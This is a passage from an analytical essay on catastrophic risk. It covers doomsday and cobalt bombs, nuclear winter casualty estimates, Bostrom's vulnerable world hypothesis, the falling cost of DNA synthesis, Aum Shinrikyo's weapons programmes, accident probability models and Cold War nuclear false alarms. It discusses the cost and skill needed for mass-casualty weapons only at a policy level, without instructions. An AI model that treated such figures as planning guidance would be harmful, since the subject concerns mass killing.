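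Brown also asked who would want a doomsday weapon. Szilard replied that a country might want one as a threat. If the United States were about to win a long war against the Soviet Union, the Soviet leaders could announce that they would kill everybody unless the Americans stopped, and he doubted that anyone would risk calling the bluff.

Other scientists were less sure. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported the objection that nobody knew how much continued radiation it took to kill a person, or whether doctors might find some protection. James Arnold, a scientist at the University of Chicago, studied the problem in more detail. According to the newspaper report *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, he concluded that cobalt was the only practical element for the job, that the bomb would cost at least $4 billion to $40 billion, and that building it would take perhaps five or ten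 years. Arnold doubted that it would kill everyone, but he found it ominous that existing technology came so close to being able to. The Harvard Crimson (1950) treated this as a disagreement with Szilard, but they disagreed only about whether a few people would survive and how soon it could happen.

About a decade later, the physicist W. H. Clark estimated that about 50,000 megatons of bombs "salted" with cobalt could in theory kill everyone, according to Time. This is reasonably close to Szilard's figure, since his 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would release roughly 30,000 to 40,000 megatons if all of it burned. The arsenal that the United States had in 1960 for more ordinary military purposes was also close to this scale, at 20,500 megatons.

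Clark's prices are much lower than Arnold's. The fission bomb that sets off the fusion is the expensive part, and each extra megaton adds only about $5,000. A 1,000-megaton bomb would cost about $6 million, and fifty would cost $300 million, not counting the cobalt and the project's other expenses. Clark still thought that extermination would require a major effort by a great power, and that some people in deep caves or shelters would survive. Arnold agreed that there would be survivors, so "kill nearly everyone" seems a fairer description of the cobalt bomb than "end all life".

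### Why no state is known to have built one

The most famous version of the idea came from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the air force. In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted from his 1960 book as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn imagines a device deep underground whose only function is to destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States sets it off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode there, and nobody can stop it.

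Kahn asks the reader to assume the machine would cost "say, $10 billion", about a fifth of annual US defence spending at the time, but gives no costing to support the figure. He thought the machine was feasible. His former colleague Daniel Ellsberg, in a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, recalls Kahn claiming that it would take about ten years to build and be relatively cheap. It could sit in its owner's country, so nobody would need to pay for missiles or bombers to deliver it. Edward Teller, by then the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb, denied that killing everyone was feasible.

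As far as anyone knows, no state has built a doomsday machine. One could exist in secret, but it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, so a government that had built one would have a strong reason to announce it. The plot of the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on the Soviet government waiting too long to do so.

Kahn wrote about the doomsday machine in order to argue against it, and he expected nobody to build one for several reasons. If deterrence failed, even through a coding error, the machine would kill far too many people with no chance for anyone to intervene. Putting a person in charge would not help enough, because no alliance would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the world. Building the machine might also provoke an enemy more than an attack would. He thought the superpowers had too much to lose, since both were doing fairly well in the world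 as it was, and he guessed that most leaders would sooner surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy the machine. Kahn had worried that some colonel would read about it and order one, and he was surprised to find that everyone hated the idea.

These reasons seem persuasive for two rich and cautious governments. They are weaker for the case that worried Szilard, a country that is losing a long war and has little left to lose. No nuclear-armed state has yet been in that position against an enemy bent on conquering it, so there is little evidence of what one would do.

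Another, more mundane explanation is that a state with thousands of ordinary warheads gains little from a cobalt bomb, because it can already threaten to destroy any enemy without aiming a weapon at its own population. Kahn called the arrangement in which each side would automatically destroy the other a "Homicide Pact", and thought that policymakers preferred it mainly because the enemy would do the killing. The superpowers built something fairly close to this. Ellsberg later argued that they had unknowingly built a doomsday machine, because of the effect that smoke from burning cities would have on the climate.

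### Nuclear winter

The proposed mechanism begins when a nuclear explosion over a city ignites a large area at once. The separate fires may merge into a firestorm with a powerful rising column of hot air. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that the column carries into the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the world. This soot absorbs sunlight, so the surface below cools, rainfall declines and crops fail, including in countries outside the war.

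Scientists first took the climate effects of nuclear war seriously in 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from its fires. The following year Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the study known as TTAPS, after their initials. They calculated that in their main case, a 5,000-megaton war between the superpowers, land temperatures would stay below freezing for months. They also found a severe freeze in a case with only 100 megatons, all used on cities, suggesting that the choice of targets mattered more than the total yield.

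Sagan concluded that there was probably a threshold, very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a nuclear war could wreck the world's climate, and that governments should cut their arsenals below it. The American stockpile passed through that range between about 1952 and 1955. If Sagan was right, the United States had been able to do this damage for about thirty years before any scientist pointed it out, and had built tens of thousands of warheads in the meantime.

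Critics attacked nearly every step of the TTAPS study. Frankel and colleagues list the main technical objections: the study neglected clouds, lacked an accurate model of how soot clumps together and rains out, and relied on guesses about how firestorms behave and how much fuel a city contains. A more careful treatment of the fuel estimates allowed for much milder outcomes than any in the study. Then the Cold War ended, arsenals shrank and the Department of Defense lost interest, although the scientific dispute was never settled.

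There is reason for some caution here, because a frightening effect that scientists discover late may turn out to be smaller than they first thought. In 1982, for example, the writer Jonathan Schell argued that a 10,000-megaton war could end human life by destroying the ozone layer, but researchers had already looked for ozone loss after the large atmospheric tests and had not found it.

### Whether the harm jumps or rises smoothly

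The best-known recent estimate comes from Lili Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 combined climate, crop and fishery models to work out how many people would go without food after wars of different sizes. As *Extinction of the human species* summarizes the results, more than 2 billion people could die in a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion in one between Russia and the United States. The full set of cases is more informative than these two figures. The last column below adds the direct deaths to the number without food after two years, and divides by the 6.7 billion people in the countries that the model covers:

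| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Direct deaths | Without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | about 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | about 15% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | about 23% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | about 33% |
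| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | about 40% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | about 85% |

The number of people left without food rises gradually with the amount of soot, by about 50 million for each additional million tonnes up to 47 million tonnes. Beyond that, the increase slows, partly because fewer people remain to starve. About 250 Hiroshima-sized bombs on crowded cities would reach Bostrom's 15% threshold, but the climate does not change abruptly at that point.

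The curve is smooth because Xia's team assumed that countries stop exporting food. Each country then runs short at a different level of soot, and the total across many countries rises gradually. If the world instead shared its food equally, wasted none and fed people the crops that now go to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even at 47 million tonnes of soot. Famine would begin somewhere between that level and 150 million tonnes, where crop production falls by around 90%. With good cooperation, the world would therefore have a large buffer, and the onset of famine would look much more like a threshold.

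That is a very optimistic picture of how governments would behave in the year after a nuclear war. But assuming no trade and little adaptation is pessimistic. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that researchers who assume continued trade and rapid adaptation reach a very different conclusion about how many famine deaths are inevitable.

A more physical threshold lies earlier in the chain. Soot lasts for years instead of weeks if a fire is intense enough to lift its smoke into the stratosphere. Much of the scientific disagreement is about whether the fires would be that intense. A team led by Jon Reisner predicts that they would produce and spread far less soot than Xia's team assumes, with milder effects. If modern cities mostly burn without firestorms, every outcome in the table would require many more weapons, or may be impossible.

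At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies published an independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the collapse of food supplies, and that scientists understand the climate much better than they understand burning cities or human behaviour. It also noted that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, which fits the flattening in Xia's results.

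The committee's largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, on the assumption that countries would fire about half of their stockpiles. Xia's largest case uses 4,400, more than the 4,012 that all nine nuclear states had deployed in January 2026, so the 5 billion figure probably describes an unusually large war. But the committee's scenarios of 150 and 400 warheads are in the range where Xia's team finds hundreds of millions or billions of people without food.

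### When civilization became destructible

These estimates give several possible dates, depending on what has to be destroyed:

| What the weapons could do | What it would take | When the American stockpile was that large |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a city | 1 bomb | 1945 |
| Put 66 Soviet cities out of action | more than 204 bombs | about 1950 |
| Kill 15% of humanity, mainly by famine (Xia) | about 250 small bombs on crowded cities | about 1950 |
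| Cause a nuclear winter (Sagan) | 500 to 2,000 warheads | about 1952 to 1955 |
| Kill most of humanity (Xia) | 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | about 1957 |
| Kill nearly everyone with cobalt (Clark) | 50,000 megatons | never |

Nuclear arsenals almost certainly could not have caused a worldwide famine as early as 1950. Xia's scenarios use the crowded cities of present-day South Asia, but the world had fewer large cities in 1950, and some American bombers would not have reached them. The mid-1950s is a more reasonable guess, if soot behaves as Xia's team expects.

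Bostrom also counts civilization as devastated if world output falls by more than half for longer than ten years. The United States, Western Europe and the Soviet Union produced well over half of the world's output in the 1950s, so a war that ruined all three would probably have caused such a fall even without climate effects. That war required a Soviet arsenal that could hit America with many weapons, which points to the early or mid-1960s. Civilization therefore most likely became destructible between ten and twenty years after Hiroshima, and nobody can date it more exactly without knowing how cities would burn.

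Whether this crossing was gradual depends on the danger. People could see the risk from blast coming, and within weeks of Japan's surrender air force planners had estimated how many bombs such destruction would take. For famine, the response lag had not begun when stockpiles passed the relevant size, because nobody knew of the danger. Judged by whether society could notice in time, the famine threshold was crossed abruptly, even though the warheads were built over several years.

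Scientists' late understanding of the danger only partly explains why the buildup went so far. Los Alamos scientists warned in 1945 that a modest number of hydrogen bombs might endanger the human race, and Szilard told a radio audience much the same in 1950, before anyone had built one. Both warnings had the wrong mechanism, and the earlier one also had the wrong numbers. A government that took them seriously would still have had ample reason to stop, but the world's arsenals grew for another 36 years after the broadcast. In the same broadcast, Bethe said he wanted the public to discuss the hydrogen bomb immediately because American war plans already depended so heavily on the atomic bomb, then less than five years old, that he thought the country could hardly give it up.

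## The falling cost of deliberate mass killing

Only a few governments have built nuclear arsenals, partly because nobody else could afford to. According to *Doomsday on the Cheap* (Wellerstein, 2013), a lump of gold as heavy as the Hiroshima bomb would have cost $5 million to $6 million in 1945, while the bomb's uranium cost well over $1 billion. A weapon that needs factories on that scale is fairly easy to regulate because inspectors can find the factories.

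Something equally deadly might one day be cheap. Wellerstein quotes a 1965 passage in which Herman Kahn considered how the danger of a doomsday machine would depend on its price. Kahn thought that at $10 the end of the world would be almost inevitable, and the only question was whether it would take minutes or years. He thought the danger would be much the same at several hundred thousand dollars, because enough blackmailers and psychopaths have that kind of money. At millions or tens of millions of dollars, the outlook would be much better, though still very dark. He thought the machine was unlikely to matter at its real price, which he estimated at $10 billion to $100 billion.

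### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom proposes that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilization that has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation has the meaning given earlier, such as the death of 15% of the world's population. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

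- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few (the apocalyptic residual) would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

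Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization could survive by changing one or more of these conditions in time. He describes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual carry it out.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors who can devastate civilization have strong incentives to do it.
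- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology that looks worth using has a hidden risk, and devastates civilization by accident.

Falling costs matter most for Type 1.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 Leo Szilard read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had also realized that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a metal object and some glass.

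Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But few physicists would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he and Einstein persuaded the US government to ban nuclear physics, universities would have to close their physics departments, and the expelled students would speculate about the reason until some of them worked it out. Scientists in other countries would also discover it independently.

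The government could try to get rid of the materials instead. No civilization can do without metal, but the police could confiscate glass and batteries, and the public would probably support this after a few cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with the banned materials. In the pessimistic version, societies split into factions and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. Survivors would remember how to build one, so the danger would return as soon as somebody relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

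Nobody knew in 1933 how hard it would be to produce the material for a bomb. The energy itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kiloton explosion costs around $50,000.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would rarely see a fire, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release its oxygen, so one fire could spread across the whole surface. Nobody there would suspect this until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and by then starting such a fire would be trivial.

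Nielsen partly accepts the objection that if anything so easy were possible on Earth, it would already have happened by chance. But chance tries only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange matter, while a person who understands the physics can search for the dangerous ones.

A weapon can create a Type-1 vulnerability even if no single use of it would devastate civilization, as long as it is easy enough to use. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, which would take 1,200 attacks that each kill a million people, or two that each kill a billion. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would carry out such an attack given the chance. With the weaker weapon, 15% of them would have to succeed, so it would have to be very easy to use. The stronger weapon could be fairly difficult to use, because only two attackers would have to succeed.

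### Multiplying capability by intention

The simplest model of this risk has two quantities. E is the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the hazard rate is

1 − (1 − P)ᴱ ≈ E × P,

where the approximation holds as long as E × P is small. A million actors who each have a one-in-a-billion chance of acting produce a hazard of 0.1% a year. A hundred actors with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each would produce the same hazard.

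The mathematician Joshua Cooper applied this kind of reasoning to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that any species able to travel in space will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetics, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everybody.

The physician John Sotos later built a model of how long civilizations last. It has two parameters, E for a civilization's biotechnology and P for its psychology and society, and the expected lifetime is less than 1/(E × P). Sotos estimated E from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Even with optimistic values for P, the model gives human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries. If half of the remaining civilizations die out in each median lifetime, only about one in 10²⁴ is left after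 80 of them, which could be enough to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations.

The main problem is that nobody has measured P. If a million people can end civilization and P is one in a billion, the median survival time is about 700 years. If P is one in a trillion, it is about 700,000 years. I can't see how the available evidence could distinguish these values, since both mean that almost nobody ever does it.

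The model also assumes that P stays the same as E grows, although the people who gain the capability later may differ from those who had it first. Scientists who spend ten years training for a job they value are probably less likely to want mass death than people picked at random. The actors may also not be independent, since one successful attack could inspire others.

Even if P never changes, steady growth in E can make the risk rise very quickly. Suppose that a thousand people have the capability at first, that their number doubles every two years, and that P is one in a billion:

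| Year | Capable people | Chance of catastrophe that year | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32,000 | 0.003% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 33 million | 3% | 9% |
| 36 | 262 million | 23% | 53% |

For twenty years almost nothing happens, and sixteen years later a catastrophe has more likely than not occurred.

E could also grow faster than the technology improves. Suppose the skill an attack requires falls at a steady pace, and people's skill follows a bell curve. If an attacker has to be at least five standard deviations above average, about 2,400 people in the world qualify. At four standard deviations the number is 260,000, at three it is 11 million, and at two it is 190 million. Real skills don't follow a bell curve exactly, but in most distributions many more people are near the middle than at the far end.

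### The price of DNA

Biotechnology is the usual example of a dangerous technology that is getting cheaper. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts the cost of reading one human genome at $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a 190,000-fold fall. A cost that halved every two years would have fallen only about a thousandfold over that period. In February 2026, Element Biosciences launched a benchtop machine designed to read a genome for $100 (Future Timeline, 2026).

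An attacker who wanted to build a pathogen would have to write DNA, not just read it, and the price of writing DNA has followed a different path. Carlson (2022) gives a price for synthetic genes of $4 per base (one letter of the genetic code) in 2003 and 2 cents in 2017, a halving about every 22 months. But BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) found a median advertised price of 11 cents in August 2026, with a range from 7 to 15 cents. Prices may not really have risen, because BioBricks used the list prices of four vendors and Carlson used surveys and interviews. Still, the earlier trend would have brought the price well below a tenth of a cent by now.

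Carlson offers an economic explanation. Demand for transistors keeps growing because better computer chips need more of them, but a company that makes a product with synthetic DNA may need only one copy of the final sequence, however much it sells. Many synthesis firms sold below cost and went bankrupt, and he expects prices to rise at times. Prices could still fall a lot, since synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) reports claimed prices of a tenth of a cent or less per base for short fragments made in tiny volumes.

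The price of DNA may no longer matter much. At 11 cents a base, a gene of 3,000 bases costs $330. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA, reportedly for about $100,000. Many people could afford that, but very few have the team's experience with viruses. Wellerstein makes a similar point about an earlier synthesis of poliovirus, which cost little but required a virologist with about a decade of experience on similar problems.

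### What Aum Shinrikyo could and couldn't do

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily learn from written instructions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much it matters. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, controlled about two dozen properties there, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, but later decided that they should hasten it, apparently after the cult lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary elections.

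The cult Aum Shinrikyo made hundreds of tonnes of material that it hoped was a biological weapon and released it around Tokyo. The releases are not known to have harmed anyone, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous organism, and that it would have failed at a later stage if it had. The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with cult members, said such work needs a "hands-on feel", but he thought a trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe.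 The cult did succeed with the nerve agent sarin, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*).

This is only one case, and an unusual one. Bleek attributes the failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might do better. AI systems might supply some of the missing skill, and researchers have begun to test this in trials. But the case is good evidence against estimating E from the price of materials, because Aum had far more money than it needed and still didn't belong in the count.

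### Whether small groups have become deadlier

If destructive capability were spreading to individuals and small groups, we might expect them to kill more people. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see anybody show such a trend. He lists guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes as supposed examples, and knows of no data series that shows growing harm from any of them.

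Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. This seems too strong. In 2015 one airline pilot killed 149 other people by crashing his plane, and it's hard to think of an ancient equivalent, except perhaps setting fire to a crowded wooden city. Hanson also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. When Sandberg looked at Dupuy's index of weapon lethality per dollar, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle scored about the same, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

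This is a good reason to doubt that E has been growing steadily for decades, but a weaker reason to dismiss "easy nukes", which would come from a single discovery and needn't follow any trend. Before 1945, no one could have predicted nuclear weapons from a graph of deaths per bomb.

### Who would want to kill that many people

Few groups have tried to get weapons of mass destruction. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, judged the current threat from each of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be very low. Al-Qaeda gave its biological work to someone unqualified, who achieved nothing. Islamic State made poor-quality mustard agent in 2015, when it controlled a large city, and its use caused no reported deaths. Both groups were much weaker by 2018, and Leitenberg couldn't identify any others that should cause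 concern.

The important exception is the series of anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. Leitenberg attributes them to a highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence laboratory. The researcher had the skill that Aum lacked, but posted only small amounts, which someone trying to kill as many people as possible would not do.

Most terrorists have good reason not to want a global catastrophe. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) points out that the Irish Republican Army couldn't have reunited Ireland by annihilating humanity, and that Islamic State needed a Middle East to rule. The people who might want everyone dead are much rarer. Torres lists apocalyptic believers, some radical environmentalists, people who want to kill as many others as they can before they die, and utilitarians who aim only to minimize suffering. Some of these people may not appear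 dangerous until a weapon that could kill everyone is available.

Bostrom's threshold is lower than extinction, so someone could cross it without wanting everybody dead. They might release a pathogen to hurt one country, or threaten to release one for money, and then lose control of it. The group of people who might cross the threshold is therefore larger than Torres's list, though probably still small.

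The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the size of the hazard. If the hazard had been 1% a year since the Tokyo attack, the chance of no catastrophe in the next thirty years would still have been about 74%. Thirty years without one is strong evidence only against a hazard of about 10% a year or more. The failed attempts are more informative, because they show how far the attackers were from succeeding.

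Reducing the number of people with such motives might help less than the formula suggests. In the formula, halving P halves a small hazard. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the total risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be, so the number of willing people needed for devastation could be anywhere from one to thousands. Halving the residual saves civilization only if that number lies between the residual's old size and its new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, the chance of this is 5% to 10%.

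### Whether protection gets cheaper too

A biologist who commented on Wellerstein's post argued that biological weapons differ from nuclear ones because the technology that makes it easier to build a virus also makes it easier to build a vaccine, whereas stopping a missile costs more than launching it. The biologist added that people have evolved strong defences against disease, and that a pathogen can't be equally good at spreading, hiding and killing.

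Wellerstein replied that vaccines take time to develop and deliver, and that a virus could spread widely before anyone noticed. The coronavirus pandemic gave some support to both. Regulators authorized the first vaccines exceptionally quickly, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but well over a million people had already died.

The trend in DNA prices is somewhat encouraging, because reading DNA has become much cheaper than writing it, and defenders need to read DNA to detect an unfamiliar pathogen and track its spread. But defence has to improve quickly to keep up with a growing number of attackers. If that number doubles every two years, the share of attacks that get through must halve every two years to keep the hazard constant.

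Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the dangers or at least soon after them. Nielsen agrees with the aim but notes that markets undersupply safety, because a company that makes everybody safer can't charge everybody for it. He suggests taxes on harmful technologies might help. Neither approach would help against a danger that has no affordable defence.

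### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom thinks the only general solution to vulnerabilities of that kind is to change the default condition. Preventive policing would let a state intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines an extreme version in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that, at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

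The main objection is that such a system would be an excellent tool for a dictator. Bostrom acknowledges this, and also that constant recording might make people timid and conformist. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, because totalitarianism creates some of the people who want to destroy civilization. His example comes from a Chinese novel in which a scientist invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. P plausibly depends on how governments treat people, though a novel isn't evidence of how often oppression has this effect.

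False alarms would be another serious problem. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even to meet that standard, the system could flag no more than one innocent person in ten thousand.

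Policing in most countries wouldn't be enough if a single attack could kill billions, because an attacker could work in a country that refused to take part. Bostrom therefore also wants global governance strong enough to make every state comply. The main objection is that a world government could come under the control of a bad ideology or a narrow interest group. There would be no outside competitor to show that a better system was possible, so the mistake might be permanent.

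Bostrom says almost nothing in his paper about the downsides of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson objects that anyone looking for new reasons in favour of stronger governance should also look for new reasons against it. He also worries that governments handle extreme scenarios particularly badly, and that it may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more governance would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause.

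Less drastic measures can provide partial protection. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that people don't own synthesis machines, and that certain laboratories could screen their staff more carefully. These measures work best while a dangerous technique still needs special equipment or training, a period he thinks might last several years. If someone published a simple method that used common materials, there could be only hours or days to respond, and neither measure would help much.

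## Whether accidents become likelier as the effort needed falls

Somebody might kill billions of people by mistake, even if nobody ever wanted to. Such a mistake seems more likely as destruction takes less work. Laboratory workers often spill things, for example, whereas nobody assembles a hydrogen bomb by accident.

The argument has four steps:

1. If a catastrophe takes a vast, coordinated effort, no slip can supply that effort, so it won't happen by accident.
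2. As the effort falls, fewer things have to go wrong together.
3. A technology that takes less effort also attracts more users, who run more operations and have more chances to slip.
4. Catastrophic accidents therefore become more likely.

Suppose that workers around the world carry out 10,000 hazardous operations a year, and that each safeguard fails in 1 operation out of 100, independently of the others. If an accident requires k failures in the same operation, the expected number of accidents a year is 10,000 × 0.01ᵏ:

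| Failures needed together | Chance per operation | Expected accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

If an accident requires five failures, its chance of happening is about one in a million a year. If it requires only two, the expected number of accidents worldwide is about one a year, and the chance of at least one in any given year is 63%.

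The second step of the argument matters much more here than the third. Ten times as many operations would mean ten times as many accidents, but if an accident required one fewer failure, there would be a hundred times as many. To bring the annual chance of an accident back to one in a million with only two safeguards, each could fail only once in 100,000 operations, a thousand times less often than before.

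### Failures that share a cause

Real safeguards often fail together. A power cut can stop a laboratory's ventilation and its alarms at the same moment, and a tired technician who skips one check is more likely to skip the next. Suppose that one operation in a million meets some cause that defeats every safeguard at once. This adds 0.01 expected accidents a year, however many safeguards there are:

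| Failures needed together | Independent failures only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.01 |

With five safeguards, the rare shared cause makes accidents ten thousand times more likely. Because that risk is already higher, going from five safeguards to two raises it by a factor of about 100 rather than a million, which weakens the argument that accidents become more likely as the effort needed falls.

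A shared cause of this kind produced a false alarm in the American missile warning system on 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same attack appeared simultaneously at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces and at the Pentagon's command centre. NORAD's computer was feeding all three displays, so their agreement did not confirm the attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display.

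In *NORAD False Alarm*, William Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had written for President Carter. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Brown reported that officers noticed anomalies within a minute, because they also received information directly from the sensors, bypassing the faulty computer. This information exposed the error because the radars that should have seen the missiles were working normally and detected nothing, and the satellites showed no launches.

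### Weapons that somebody has already built

Nuclear weapons are a serious problem for the first step of the argument. An arsenal takes vast effort to build, but its owners have deliberately made it quick to fire. Once it exists, an accident requires only a mistaken decision to launch.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish an accidental launch, in which a weapon is launched without orders from leaders, from an inadvertent attack, in which leaders wrongly conclude they are under attack and order what they think is retaliation. Both count as accidents here because nobody wanted the war.

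In the American procedure, operators hold a conference to check a signal from one sensor system. If a second sensor system supports the signal, they call a more serious conference. They brief the president only at the third stage, and the president might then have anything from half an hour to almost no time to decide. Between 1977 and 1983, false signals led to the first stage about a thousand times and to the second stage six times, but never to the third.

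In June 1980, seven months after the test software incident, a cheap computer chip failed at NORAD. NORAD's routine messages reported "000" missiles launched, but the fault replaced some of the zeros with twos, so commanders received warnings of 2 and then 200 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Again, the sensors showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert.

Brown concluded from the first incident that the system had caught its own errors before they could spread. He told Carter that officials had correctly dismissed the threat in less than six minutes. Other declassified documents do not fit easily with this account. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. In a well-known story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call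 in the middle of the night and was about to wake the president when another call cancelled the warning. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, told this story second-hand, and documents released since then cast some doubt on it.

In the most famous false alarm, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch with "high reliability", and then several more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and he had no confirmation from radar (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). He told his commanders that the alarm was false.

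Sunlight reflecting off clouds probably caused the false signal. In an analysis on armscontrol.ru, Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol explain that the satellite watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to reduce unwanted background light. Near the autumn equinox, however, that angle meant the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

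Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, thinks Petrov acted with courage but doubts that he prevented a war, though people often say he saved the world. Podvig told Korducki that several higher command centres would have assessed the alarm. Even if all of them had believed it, the leadership would have issued only a preliminary command, which made a launch order possible, and would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the order itself.

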